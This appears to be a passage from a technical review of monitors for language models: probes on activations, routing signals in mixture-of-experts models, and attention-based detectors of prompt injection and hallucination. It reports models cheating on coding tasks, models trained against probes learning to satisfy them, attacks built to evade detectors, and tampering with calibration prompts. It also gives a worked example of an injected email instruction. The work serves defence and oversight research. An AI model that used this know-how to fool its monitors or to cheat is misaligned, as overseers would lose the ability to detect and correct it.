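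The activation score's success at detecting cheating may also be partly misleading. About three quarters of the cheating came from the half-and-half model, so a monitor could do quite well just by identifying which model was running. Within that model, the score still reached an AUROC of 0.834, but this was in the most favourable of several settings and with only 39 cases. In the pooled results, catching 68% of cheating one step ahead would mean flagging a fifth of all steps for a second monitor to check, and about 91% of those flags would be false.

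## Whether probes survive a model update

A probe's weights fit one version of one model. The weight for the 500th number in an activation is useful only while that number keeps the role it had during the probe's training. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved from one to the other did no better than chance. Different companies had trained the two models separately, so there was no reason for numbers in the same position to have the same role in both.

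Updating a model disrupts a probe less than replacing the model does, because further training starts from the old parameters. An old probe often still ranks prompts well on the new version, but its threshold may no longer work.

### How a small rotation breaks a threshold

For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives an activation (x₁, x₂) a score of x₁. If harmless prompts have activations scattered around (0, 10) and harmful ones around (4, 10), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 95% of the harmful ones.

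Now suppose an update rotates every activation by 10 degrees around (0, 0). In terms of the old coordinates, the score becomes 0.985x₁ + 0.174x₂. Before the update, x₂ had no effect on the score. It is close to 10 for every prompt, so it now adds about 1.7 to every score. A harmless prompt at (1, 10) goes from 1.0 to 2.7 and crosses the threshold.

| Activations | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
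|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 4.0 | 1% | 95% | 0.9977 |
| Rotated 10 degrees one way | 1.7 | 5.7 | 28% | over 99.9% | 0.9973 |
| Rotated 10 degrees the other way | −1.7 | 2.2 | 0.002% | 45% | 0.9973 |

All the scores move together, as they do when a new subject or writing style shifts the activations, so AUROC hardly changes. An operator would soon notice a false positive rate of 28%. A rotation in the opposite direction is more dangerous, because the monitor misses over half of the harmful prompts and the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement.

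Real updates can rotate activations further than this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in four base models (models without chat training) and eight models trained from them. The direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the base models' probes never fell by more than 0.015. A probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to that vector.

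### The June 2026 benchmark

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the probes unchanged on versions of the models updated in twelve ways. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. The fine-tuning data covered general instructions, safety or the removal of private data. One of the seven, QLoRA, applied the safety fine-tuning to a quantised model.

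Quantisation did little damage to the probes. Only 1.9% of the tests on quantised models showed an AUROC loss of 0.05 or more, compared with 45% of those on fine-tuned models. This makes sense because quantisation is designed to leave a model's behaviour unchanged, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. In about 14% of the fine-tuning tests, AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. QLoRA was the most damaging update. Merging the added parameters into the model, rather than keeping them separate, made almost no difference.

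The four monitors also differed greatly. The table pools all the updates, a third of which were quantisation, so the losses from fine-tuning alone would be larger.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false positive rate | Tests with a loss of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
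| High-stakes content | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal or compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

Private data was the hardest case, partly because some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled it. The refusal monitor was the most stable, but its labels indicate whether a model should refuse a prompt, not whether it did. Its stability therefore doesn't show that a probe would detect when fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing.

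The high-stakes monitor's AUROC fell only slightly, but its recall fell more than any other monitor's. The recall figures are rough because each test had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one or two of them to score above the threshold.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the losses before anyone tested a probe on the updated model. The predictor used the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements such as the distance between the two classes of activations. It required no new labels.

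For a kind of update absent from its training data, the predictor's ranking of the losses correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a language model absent from that data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, so the predictor added very little. The study covered only two models, which gave the predictor little chance to learn how models differ.

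A prediction is most useful to a team with hundreds of probes and too little time to check them all. With only a few probes, it is easier to measure the loss. Running 1,000 stored prompts of 100 tokens through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about five seconds of arithmetic on an A100. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide what to check first, not to replace checking.

### Repairing the direction

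Fine-tuning usually moved the signal without destroying it. Duan recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC by retraining probes on the updated activations.

An easier repair, called realignment, needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts each activation x from the new model into an estimate of the old model's activation. The old probe, with weights w, then scores Ax. Because w·(Ax) equals (Aᵀw)·x, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, the operator can calculate Aᵀw once and use it as the new weights, so realignment adds no computation when the probe is in use.

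Of the 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the typical results were much better. The private-data probes returned to an AUROC of between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Because realignment always sufficed, the benchmark provides no evidence on the more involved repairs that Duan had planned to try next, such as training a new classifier on a few labelled examples.

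Probes may be harder to repair after larger changes to a model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training with probes, describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks. General deception probes fell from an AUROC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when researchers retrained them on the changed model. A new probe trained on this kind of cheating still detected it perfectly, so the activations still showed whether the model was cheating, but no longer in a way that probes could learn to recognise from general examples of deception.

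### Resetting the threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether an old threshold still gives the intended false positive rate, which Duan's benchmark did not test. They studied 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and then kept it fixed.

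The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. When Mistral's chat model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and AUROC fell by 0.0043. None of the 18 tests showed a large loss of AUROC by Duan's criteria, so an operator who checked only for that would have missed these changes.

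Most of the failures came from updates that started with a base model, where the rate at least doubled in nine of ten tests. Companies usually monitor models that have already learned to follow instructions. Among the eight updates that started from such models, the rate doubled once and fell sharply once. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. Two failures in eight are still too many for an operator to assume that an old threshold will work.

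The operator can restore a 1% false positive rate by running about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score. In the two-number example, this would raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.06 and leave recall at 95%. In nine of Shire and Kim's tests, resetting the threshold brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

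A single reset is less precise than those averages because it depends on only ten prompts. By chance alone, the true rate would usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. An operator who wants a rate of 0.1% needs about 10,000 prompts for the same relative precision.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost recall. After the largest rise, recall at the old threshold went from 39.6% to 79.1%, but only because the monitor flagged so much more. With the threshold reset, recall was 35.1%, slightly worse than before the update. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that recall fell below 2%.

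An operator who realigns or retrains a probe has to set its threshold again afterwards. One common way of fitting the realignment matrix left the false positive rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 18 of Shire and Kim's tests, and another did so in 10.

### The upkeep of probes and guard classifiers

A guard classifier gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it, so the operator can keep its weights and threshold after replacing the monitored model. The operator should still check the guard on the new model's answers, which may differ in style. Updating the guard itself requires a new threshold, but the operator chooses when to do that.

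Suppose a hosting company serves 200 customers' fine-tuned versions of one open model and monitors each for four kinds of content. If it uses probes, it has 800 thresholds to check, and more work whenever a customer fine-tunes again. With a shared guard classifier, it would have at most four thresholds to check.

Retraining a probe takes little computation relative to the needs of a large service. Retraining on 70,000 prompts of 500 tokens each takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations if the monitored model has 70 billion parameters. A guard model with 8 billion parameters uses that much on about 306,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens. By using the probe instead of the guard, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would save as much computation as retraining used in about 45 minutes. A service with 1,000 exchanges a day would need 10 months and might have replaced its model by then.

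Labelling examples can cost more than retraining the probe. A request for help with a weapon is harmful whichever model receives it, so operators can reuse labelled requests after an update. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so a deception probe may need new examples and labels for each model.

Bakker and Louizos tested a way to move probes between models without labels. They gave the probe the angles between an activation and the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, instead of the activation itself. Two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, but each model produces one angle per anchor, so the same probe can read both. Setting up a new model takes one pass over the unlabelled anchors.

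The method works only some of the time. On answers to one collection of prompts, probes moved between models had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for probes trained on the same model. On model families outside the original group, the results for harmful content ranged from 0.575 to 0.876, so an operator would still need labelled examples to check whether the move had worked. With 600 anchors and all the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the method needs about 160 million operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many as a linear probe but a hundredth as many as a guard of that size.

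### What to do at each release

These results suggest the following routine for an operator who uses probes:

1. Before the release, store harmless prompts from ordinary traffic and labelled harmful prompts that played no part in training the probe. Restrict who can change them, and keep the old model available for realignment.
2. Run the stored prompts through the new model exactly as it will run in use, with the same chat format, system instructions and quantisation.
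3. Measure the false positive rate at the old threshold, and reset the threshold if the rate has moved.
4. Measure recall at the new threshold, separately for each kind of harm. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, a deliberately altered update hid a single category of harmful prompts from the probe without setting off checks on the overall AUROC or false positive rate.
5. If recall has fallen too far, realign the probe or retrain it, then set the threshold again and repeat the measurements.
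6. Release the model, probe and threshold together, so that nobody can pair a new model with an old threshold by accident. Then keep sending a random sample of unflagged traffic to a second monitor, as OpenAI does with its agents.

An operator with good labels can skip realignment and retrain the monitor, which may even improve it. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truthfulness made fewer errors on the more fully trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, whatever the number of labels.

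### Keeping some monitors out of training

Training a model against its own probe can teach it to satisfy the probe without behaving any better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this with probes that stayed fixed during training, but found that continually updated probes did improve behaviour. There is therefore a case for using some probes in training, but developers should choose other monitors before training begins and keep them out of it to check the result.

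A reserved monitor can become less reliable even though it isn't used in training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model against one monitor sometimes made others worse at recognising cheating. In some runs, a reserved monitor gave cheating lower scores but still separated it from honest work, so a new threshold would have made the monitor useful again. The experiments covered one model and one kind of task, and the size of the effect was very uncertain. Developers can check their own monitors for this effect by testing the reserved ones on known cases several times during training, provided they don't then adjust the training to improve those scores.

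## Expert routing as a warning signal

The probes described so far read activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a monitor can also read a much smaller signal, the router's choice of experts for each token at each layer. If harmful requests tend to go to different experts than harmless ones, a monitor could detect harmful requests from these choices alone.

### From router scores to a table of frequencies

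Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 32 layers with eight experts each. Each layer's router has a list of 4,096 weights for every expert. It multiplies each list by the token's activation h, just as a linear probe does, and gets eight scores:

scores = P·h

Here P is a table whose rows are the eight lists. Suppose the two highest scores are 2.1 for expert 3 and 1.7 for expert 6. The token goes to those two experts, and softmax over the two scores gives their outputs weights of 0.60 and 0.40.

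The choice of experts depends on context as well as the word. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about programming. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent "apple" to mostly the same experts in both texts, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compares whole prompts by counting how often Mixtral chose each expert at each layer and dividing by the total number of choices at that layer. A 50-token prompt produces 100 choices per layer, two per token. If 20 of them are expert 3, its frequency is 0.20, whereas an even spread would give 0.125. A prompt of any length gives 256 frequencies (32 layers × 8 experts). A classifier can compute a weighted sum of them, as a linear probe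 does with an activation.

The table averages over all tokens, so it has the same weakness on long prompts as Google's mean probe. If 20 harmful tokens in a prompt of 100,000 all went to the same expert, that expert's frequency would rise by at most 0.0001.

### How many bits the choices contain

Mixtral chooses two of eight experts for each token at each layer. Each choice has 28 possible outcomes, so it contains at most log₂ 28, or about 4.8, bits of information, which adds up to at most about 154 bits per token over 32 layers. A single Mixtral activation has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits, over 400 times as many. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the routing choices would fit into about 19 kilobytes, while the activations from one layer would take 8.2 megabytes.

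Models with many small experts have far more possible combinations:

| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Combinations | Bits per layer | Layers | Bits per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 28 | 4.8 | 32 | 154 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 15.1 | 24 | 363 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 32.0 | 16 | 513 |

The real amounts are lower because routers use some combinations more than others and the choices at different layers are related. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how unevenly gpt-oss-20b uses its combinations on ordinary web text. Accounting for this unevenness lowered the limit from 363 bits to 206.

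The expert choices can carry enough information to identify each token, which takes 17.6 bits with the model's vocabulary of 201,088. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder on 100 million tokens to reconstruct text from the expert choices alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. The choices therefore contain most of the text's information, but a simple classifier may still be unable to detect harmful requests from them.

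### Why routing may add little to a probe

The router computes its scores from the same activation that a probe could read. Suppose a monitor takes a weighted sum of the eight scores, with weights u. Then

u·(P·h) = (Pᵀu)·h

where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is a linear probe on h with the weights Pᵀu. A monitor of this kind is therefore a probe restricted to combinations of the router's eight lists, which the developers trained for another purpose. An ordinary probe can use those combinations or any other direction in the 4,096 dimensions. Keeping only the numbers of the chosen experts discards still more detail.

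Wang and colleagues checked the relationship in five models. Tokens with similar activations had similar router scores, but so did some tokens with very different activations. Routing can therefore hide differences that a probe could detect. Training may make this worse, because developers often include a penalty that makes the router spread tokens evenly over the experts. In a simplified model, Wang and colleagues proved that this penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens have in common, so it might ignore a sign of harm that is present in every token of a long passage.

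This argument holds only within one layer. The routing choices at all 32 layers depend on 32 activations, so they could contain information that a probe on a single layer misses. *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free* (2024) applied this idea by combining the routing weights from every layer into one description of the input. But a probe can also read every layer, as the one in Claude does.

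The better reason to use routing is that the classifier has fewer weights to learn. A classifier on Mixtral's frequency table has 256, compared with 131,072 for a linear probe on all 32 layers. With only 200 labelled prompts, the smaller classifier is plausibly less likely to overfit, but this is unproven because the routing detectors built so far learned from thousands of examples.

Routing choices are compact enough that an operator could also log them and train a new monitor on them later. The text is even smaller, though, and an operator who keeps it can recover the routing by running the model again. Logging the routing saves that computation, but the log needs the same protection as the text. Nuriyev and Kulp found that replacing some of the choices with random ones made reconstruction of the text less accurate but did not prevent it. A frequency table would presumably reveal less,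 because it discards the order of the tokens.

### Small differences in Mixtral, sharper ones elsewhere

Siddiky (May 2026) compared Mixtral's routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. An expert counted as favouring one group if its average frequencies in the two groups differed by at least 0.05 and the higher one was at least 0.08. Of the 256 combinations of layer and expert, 216 were shared, 22 favoured harmless prompts and 18 favoured harmful ones.

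The model used its experts in much the same way for harmless and harmful prompts. The 176 most-used combinations accounted for 80% of all choices for harmless prompts, compared with 174 for harmful ones. In the last eight layers, the choices for harmful prompts were spread slightly more evenly, equivalent to 7.1 equally used experts instead of 6.8. Siddiky points out that Mixtral's developers had already found that its routing follows grammar more than subject matter, which may explain why the differences are so small.

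Even the 40 combinations that favoured one group are weak evidence. Siddiky chose the cut-offs after looking at the data, and with ten prompts per group, one or two unusual prompts can shift an average considerably. Siddiky also didn't train a classifier on the frequencies or test them on new prompts, so the study gives no recall or false positive rate.

In June, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) published a larger comparison, *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They measured routing on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, an open model with 64 small experts per layer. For the last five tokens of each prompt, they counted only the highest-scoring expert at each layer. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts were chosen equally often in both groups of prompts, and a few differed sharply. In Mixtral, the differences were spread over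 more of the experts.

The researchers summarised this with entropy, which is lower if fewer experts account for the differences. They then repeated the calculation with all the chosen experts:

| Experts counted | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring only | 1.42 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| All chosen | 2.20 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

Much of the apparent concentration therefore came from ignoring the other chosen experts. Counting all of them brought OLMoE close to Mixtral. When the researchers also added a long safety instruction to the prompts, the two were equal at 3.15. Only gpt-oss-20b remained clearly more concentrated.

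Looking only at the top expert is especially misleading in gpt-oss-20b, where the top expert's weight is on average only 1.1 times the fourth's. A tiny change in the activation could put a different expert first while hardly changing the layer's output. A monitor that counts all four chosen experts, or uses their scores, should be less sensitive to such near-ties.

### A detector for harmful requests

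Two studies from 2026 trained detectors on routing signals. Both used benchmarks, and no published study has tested a routing monitor in deployment.

In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied requests that combine an image with text, including some where each part is harmless alone but the combination is not. Their detector applies a linear classifier to the router scores of every expert at every layer for the last token of the request. For Alibaba's Qwen3-VL this means 6,144 scores, so the detector needs only about 12,000 operations per request. It flags a request before the model starts to answer.

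The researchers also trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-VL's final layer. The table shows the percentage of errors, meaning refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones.

| Request | No detector | Routing detector | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmful only in combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmful text, harmless image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
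| Harmless text, harmful image | 84.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| Both harmful | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 33.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

These figures measure the detector and the model together, since Qwen3-VL may itself refuse a request that the detector misses. The detector's own recall may therefore be lower than it appears from the table.

The routing detector did slightly better overall than the probe, mainly because it refused fewer harmless requests. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test requests of each kind. If so, the routing detector wrongly refused 11 harmless requests and the probe 19. The comparison also favours routing, because the routing detector used all 48 layers and the probe used only one. The detector's 6,144 router scores outnumber the 2,048 values in one of the model's activations, so the comparison doesn't test whether a smaller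 signal is easier to learn from. The detector also needs the scores of all the experts, so a log of the chosen ones wouldn't be enough to run it.

The result did not depend on any small group of experts. When Yang and colleagues trained the detector on eight randomly chosen experts per layer, out of 128, it refused 10.7% of harmless requests and let through 17.0% of requests with a harmful image, which is only moderately worse than when trained on all 128.

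The detector depended much more on which kinds of harm it had seen in training. When its training data had no examples pairing a harmful image with harmless text, the model answered 83.4% of such requests, almost as many as with no detector. When the training data left out requests whose image and text were harmful only in combination, the share of those requests that the model answered rose from 2% to 32%.

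On two other collections of harmful requests, the detector blocked every request. But neither test included harmless requests from the same source, so the detector may have been reacting partly to unfamiliar material. Results from Kimi-VL, the other model in the study, show some sign of this. Its score on general exam questions fell from 43% to 37% with the detector on. If the blocked questions were as hard for the model as the rest, the detector blocked about one in seven questions.

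A detector trained on requests may also fail on answers. Wang and colleagues found that a model's routing while it reads a prompt does not predict its routing while it writes the answer. They also found that when two models solved the same maths problem, their expert patterns were no more alike than patterns for different problems. Each model would therefore need its own routing monitor, just as it needs its own probes.

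### A detector for false answers

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses routing to look for false statements in the answers of OLMoE and Google's Gemma 4. Its detector, InnerExpert, combines how often each expert is chosen with measures such as the router's uncertainty and disagreement among the chosen experts' outputs. It also uses summaries of activations and attention. The researchers trained it on answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025, which another language model had labelled, and tested it on newer questions and four other collections.

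They compared it with HaluNet, a small neural network that reads activations and next-token probabilities. These are average AUROCs for whole answers:

| Signal | Gemma 4 | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Router's uncertainty | 0.327 | 0.565 |
| Evenness of expert use (entropy) | 0.884 | 0.613 |
| HaluNet | 0.901 | 0.851 |
| InnerExpert, best version | 0.912 | 0.882 |

No single routing measure worked well on both models. On Gemma 4, the router tended to be more uncertain on true answers than on false ones. Wang and colleagues had found that routers become less confident when the words of a text are shuffled or reversed, which suggests that they might also be less confident on false answers.

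InnerExpert's lead over HaluNet is small, and four of its five versions did worse than HaluNet on Gemma 4. The published results don't include a version without the routing signals, so it's unclear how much routing contributed. The best version's threshold also worked poorly on Gemma 4, where its F1 score was 0.553, compared with 0.824 for HaluNet, despite its higher AUROC.

A more serious doubt is that much of the success of both InnerExpert and HaluNet may come from recognising whether the model had a text to copy from. The models wrote half of the answers with a reference text in the prompt and half without one. In the detectors' training data, 13% of Gemma 4's answers with the text were false, against 85% of those without it. A detector that used only the presence of the text would have had an AUROC of 0.86 on Gemma 4's answers in that data and 0.80 on OLMoE's. The test sets contained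 the same mixture, so the presence of the text would have helped to predict false answers there too.

InnerExpert was also slow. Generating 100 tokens with Gemma 4 took 3.8 seconds without a detector, 4.1 with HaluNet and 9.4 with InnerExpert. Most of InnerExpert's extra time went to extracting the signals, which include measures computed from each chosen expert's separate output. Standard software combines these outputs without keeping them, so Fonseca and colleagues had to modify it. They did not separately time the calculation of expert frequencies, but counting choices the router has already made should take very little computation.

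## Attention patterns as a warning signal

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. When an assistant summarises an email, most of the weight should fall on the user's instruction and the email's contents. If the weight moves to a sentence in the email telling the assistant to do something else, the email may contain an attack. The assistant may be making things up if the weight moves from the email to the half-written summary. Two detectors from 2024, Attention Tracker and Lookback Lens, use these ideas. Both use the model's own attention weights, unlike attention probes.

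### What an attention weight measures

*AttnTrace (2025)*, a method for tracing an answer back to the text that caused it, describes an attention weight as how much one token would influence another token's representation. This is only roughly true, because the weight is one of two factors. Each head also computes a list of numbers called a value for every earlier token, and its output is

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

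where a is the weight on a token and v is the token's value. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token of a text, whose value has a size of 0.1, and 0.2 on the word "not", whose value has a size of 3. The first token contributes 0.08 and "not" contributes 0.6, so the token with a quarter of the weight has more than seven times the effect. Later layers may then amplify or cancel either contribution.

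Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention weight without contributing much. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), weight on sinks in the prompt is not a reliable sign that an answer is based on the prompt.

Information can also reach the final token indirectly. One layer may copy a sentence's meaning into the full stop that follows it, and the final token may attend to that full stop in a later layer. The final token's attention weight on the sentence itself would then be small, even though the sentence determined the answer. To establish the sentence's influence, researchers would have to remove or change it and see whether the answer changed.

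### Detecting hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of its original instructions. The injection is indirect if it arrives in outside material, such as a web page, and direct if the user types it.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that during an injection certain heads shift their weight from the original instruction to the inserted one. Their detector looks at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and calculates a focus score:

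focus score = average over the chosen heads of [total weight on the original instruction]

A low score suggests an attack. The released code divides each head's total by that head's combined attention weight on the instruction and the outside text.

Suppose the instruction is "Summarise this email". One chosen head puts 0.60 of its weight on the instruction and 0.20 on the email, and another puts 0.40 and 0.10, with the rest on formatting tokens. The instruction's share of the weight on these two texts is 0.75 for the first head and 0.80 for the second, so the focus score, which is their average, is 0.775. An attacker then adds a line to the email telling the model to write "approved" instead. If the weights change to 0.20 and 0.60 for the first head and 0.15 and 0.45 for the second, both shares fall to 0.25, and so does the focus score. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the email.

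To choose the heads, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injection at the end. They kept a head only if

normal average − 4 × normal standard deviation > attack average + 4 × attack standard deviation

Suppose a head averages 0.70 on normal text and 0.30 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. It passes because four standard deviations below the normal average is 0.58, which is greater than 0.46, four standard deviations above the attack average. In Llama-3-8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. Using only these heads raised the AUROC on one test from 0.821 to 0.986.

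Attention Tracker was tested on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on Open-Prompt-Injection, which combines ordinary language tasks with injected ones, and at least 0.97 on a collection from the company deepset. Prompt-Guard, a small text classifier from Meta, scored 0.97 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Hung and colleagues did not compare their detector with a probe on activations.

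*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested Attention Tracker on injections into exam questions and again found a problem with the threshold. The detector's AUROC was 1.00, but at its threshold it missed 69% of the attacks while raising no false alarms. Attacks designed with the detector in mind evaded it even more often.

### Harmless instructions

Outside text often contains legitimate instructions. For example, a grammar tool's output might include an instruction for a writing assistant to use the active voice. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that includes such cases. On this test, Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of direct injections, depending on the subject area. It did better on indirect injections, missing 1% to 49%, with false positive rates of 1% to 15%.

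Their own detector uses the attention weights in every head from all tokens of the outside text to all tokens of the original instruction. A small neural network then classifies the text as containing instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, or no instructions. In the main results, the detector's miss and false positive rates were at most 1% in every subject area, although a second summary of these tests gives rates of up to 4%. A detector based on changes in activations, trained on the same data, missed 9% to 40% of direct injections and wrongly flagged 4% to 33% of harmless inputs.

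This is good evidence that attention patterns contain more information than the few heads Attention Tracker uses. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, which makes the test easier. On a separate rule-following benchmark, the better version of the detector missed 4% of conflicting instructions on Qwen3-8B and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest.

### Agents that read long tool results

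Attention Tracker's original tests used short prompts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, reproduced its high AUROC on the deepset collection, then tested it on AI agents whose tools return long, structured results. They also tested a version called AttnDA, which computes a weighted sum of every head's focus score. A head gets a large weight if its average score differs greatly between attacks and normal text and its scores vary little within each group.

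The table gives AUROCs averaged over five models. The first column of results uses heads chosen on synthetic sentences, and the other columns use detectors trained on examples from the same collection as the test.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
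| AgentDojo (agents) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker performed close to chance, and choosing new heads barely helped. This is probably because its rule keeps only heads that attend less to the instruction during an attack. In the smallest model, about 42% of heads attended more to the instruction during AgentDojo attacks, and AttnDA can also use those heads. The AgentDojo test had only 51 examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

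When Kawasaki and Lee trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another, AttnDA averaged an AUROC of 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75 and the activation probe 0.58. The probe had thousands of inputs and could easily learn the vocabulary of its training collection, while the attention detectors had one number per head. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes because this one read only the last layer. None of the three transferred well to AgentDojo, where AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.65, so an operator who monitors agents needs training examples from agents.

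### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

An injection can be present without having any effect, since models often ignore or refuse the inserted instruction. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on 2,000 injections per model and checked which ones the model had obeyed. These are the AUROCs for three of the detectors:

| Detector | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, not obeyed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, not obeyed |
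|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield, a probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Probe for exposure to an injection in tool results | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models, while PIShield was the best at detecting failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise, which gives PIShield a strong signal but also helps the model refuse. To obey an injection, the model has to use the inserted text, which shows in its attention.

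That explanation is plausible, and Hung and colleagues had already found that more successful kinds of attack drew more attention away from the instruction. But successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks used the same strengthening recipe, so a detector might have reacted to the recipe. On Qwen, only 53 of 800 did, which makes the Qwen result more convincing.

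Attention and activations could work well together as signals. *RouteGuard* (2026), which checks the skill files that agents load for malicious instructions, combines the two on the premise that attention alone is incomplete. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) uses the attention weights of the first few tokens of the answer, so it can't give a result until the model has begun to respond.

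### Checking an answer against its source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied answers that contradict or go beyond a document the model has been given. For each head and each new token, they calculate

lookback ratio = average weight per source token / (average weight per source token + average weight per new token)

where "source" covers everything in the prompt and "new" covers the answer so far. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and the answer has reached 50. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the prompt and 0.2 on the answer, the averages are 0.002 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.33. If the weight on the prompt falls to 0.4, the averages are 0.001 and 0.012, and the ratio drops to 0.08.

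Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each token produces 1,024 ratios. Lookback Lens averages them over a passage and applies the same formula as a linear probe. The researchers trained it on the model's answers to 2,655 questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. They tested it on passages marked in advance as supported or unsupported, and on windows of eight tokens, which are closer to what a live monitor would have.

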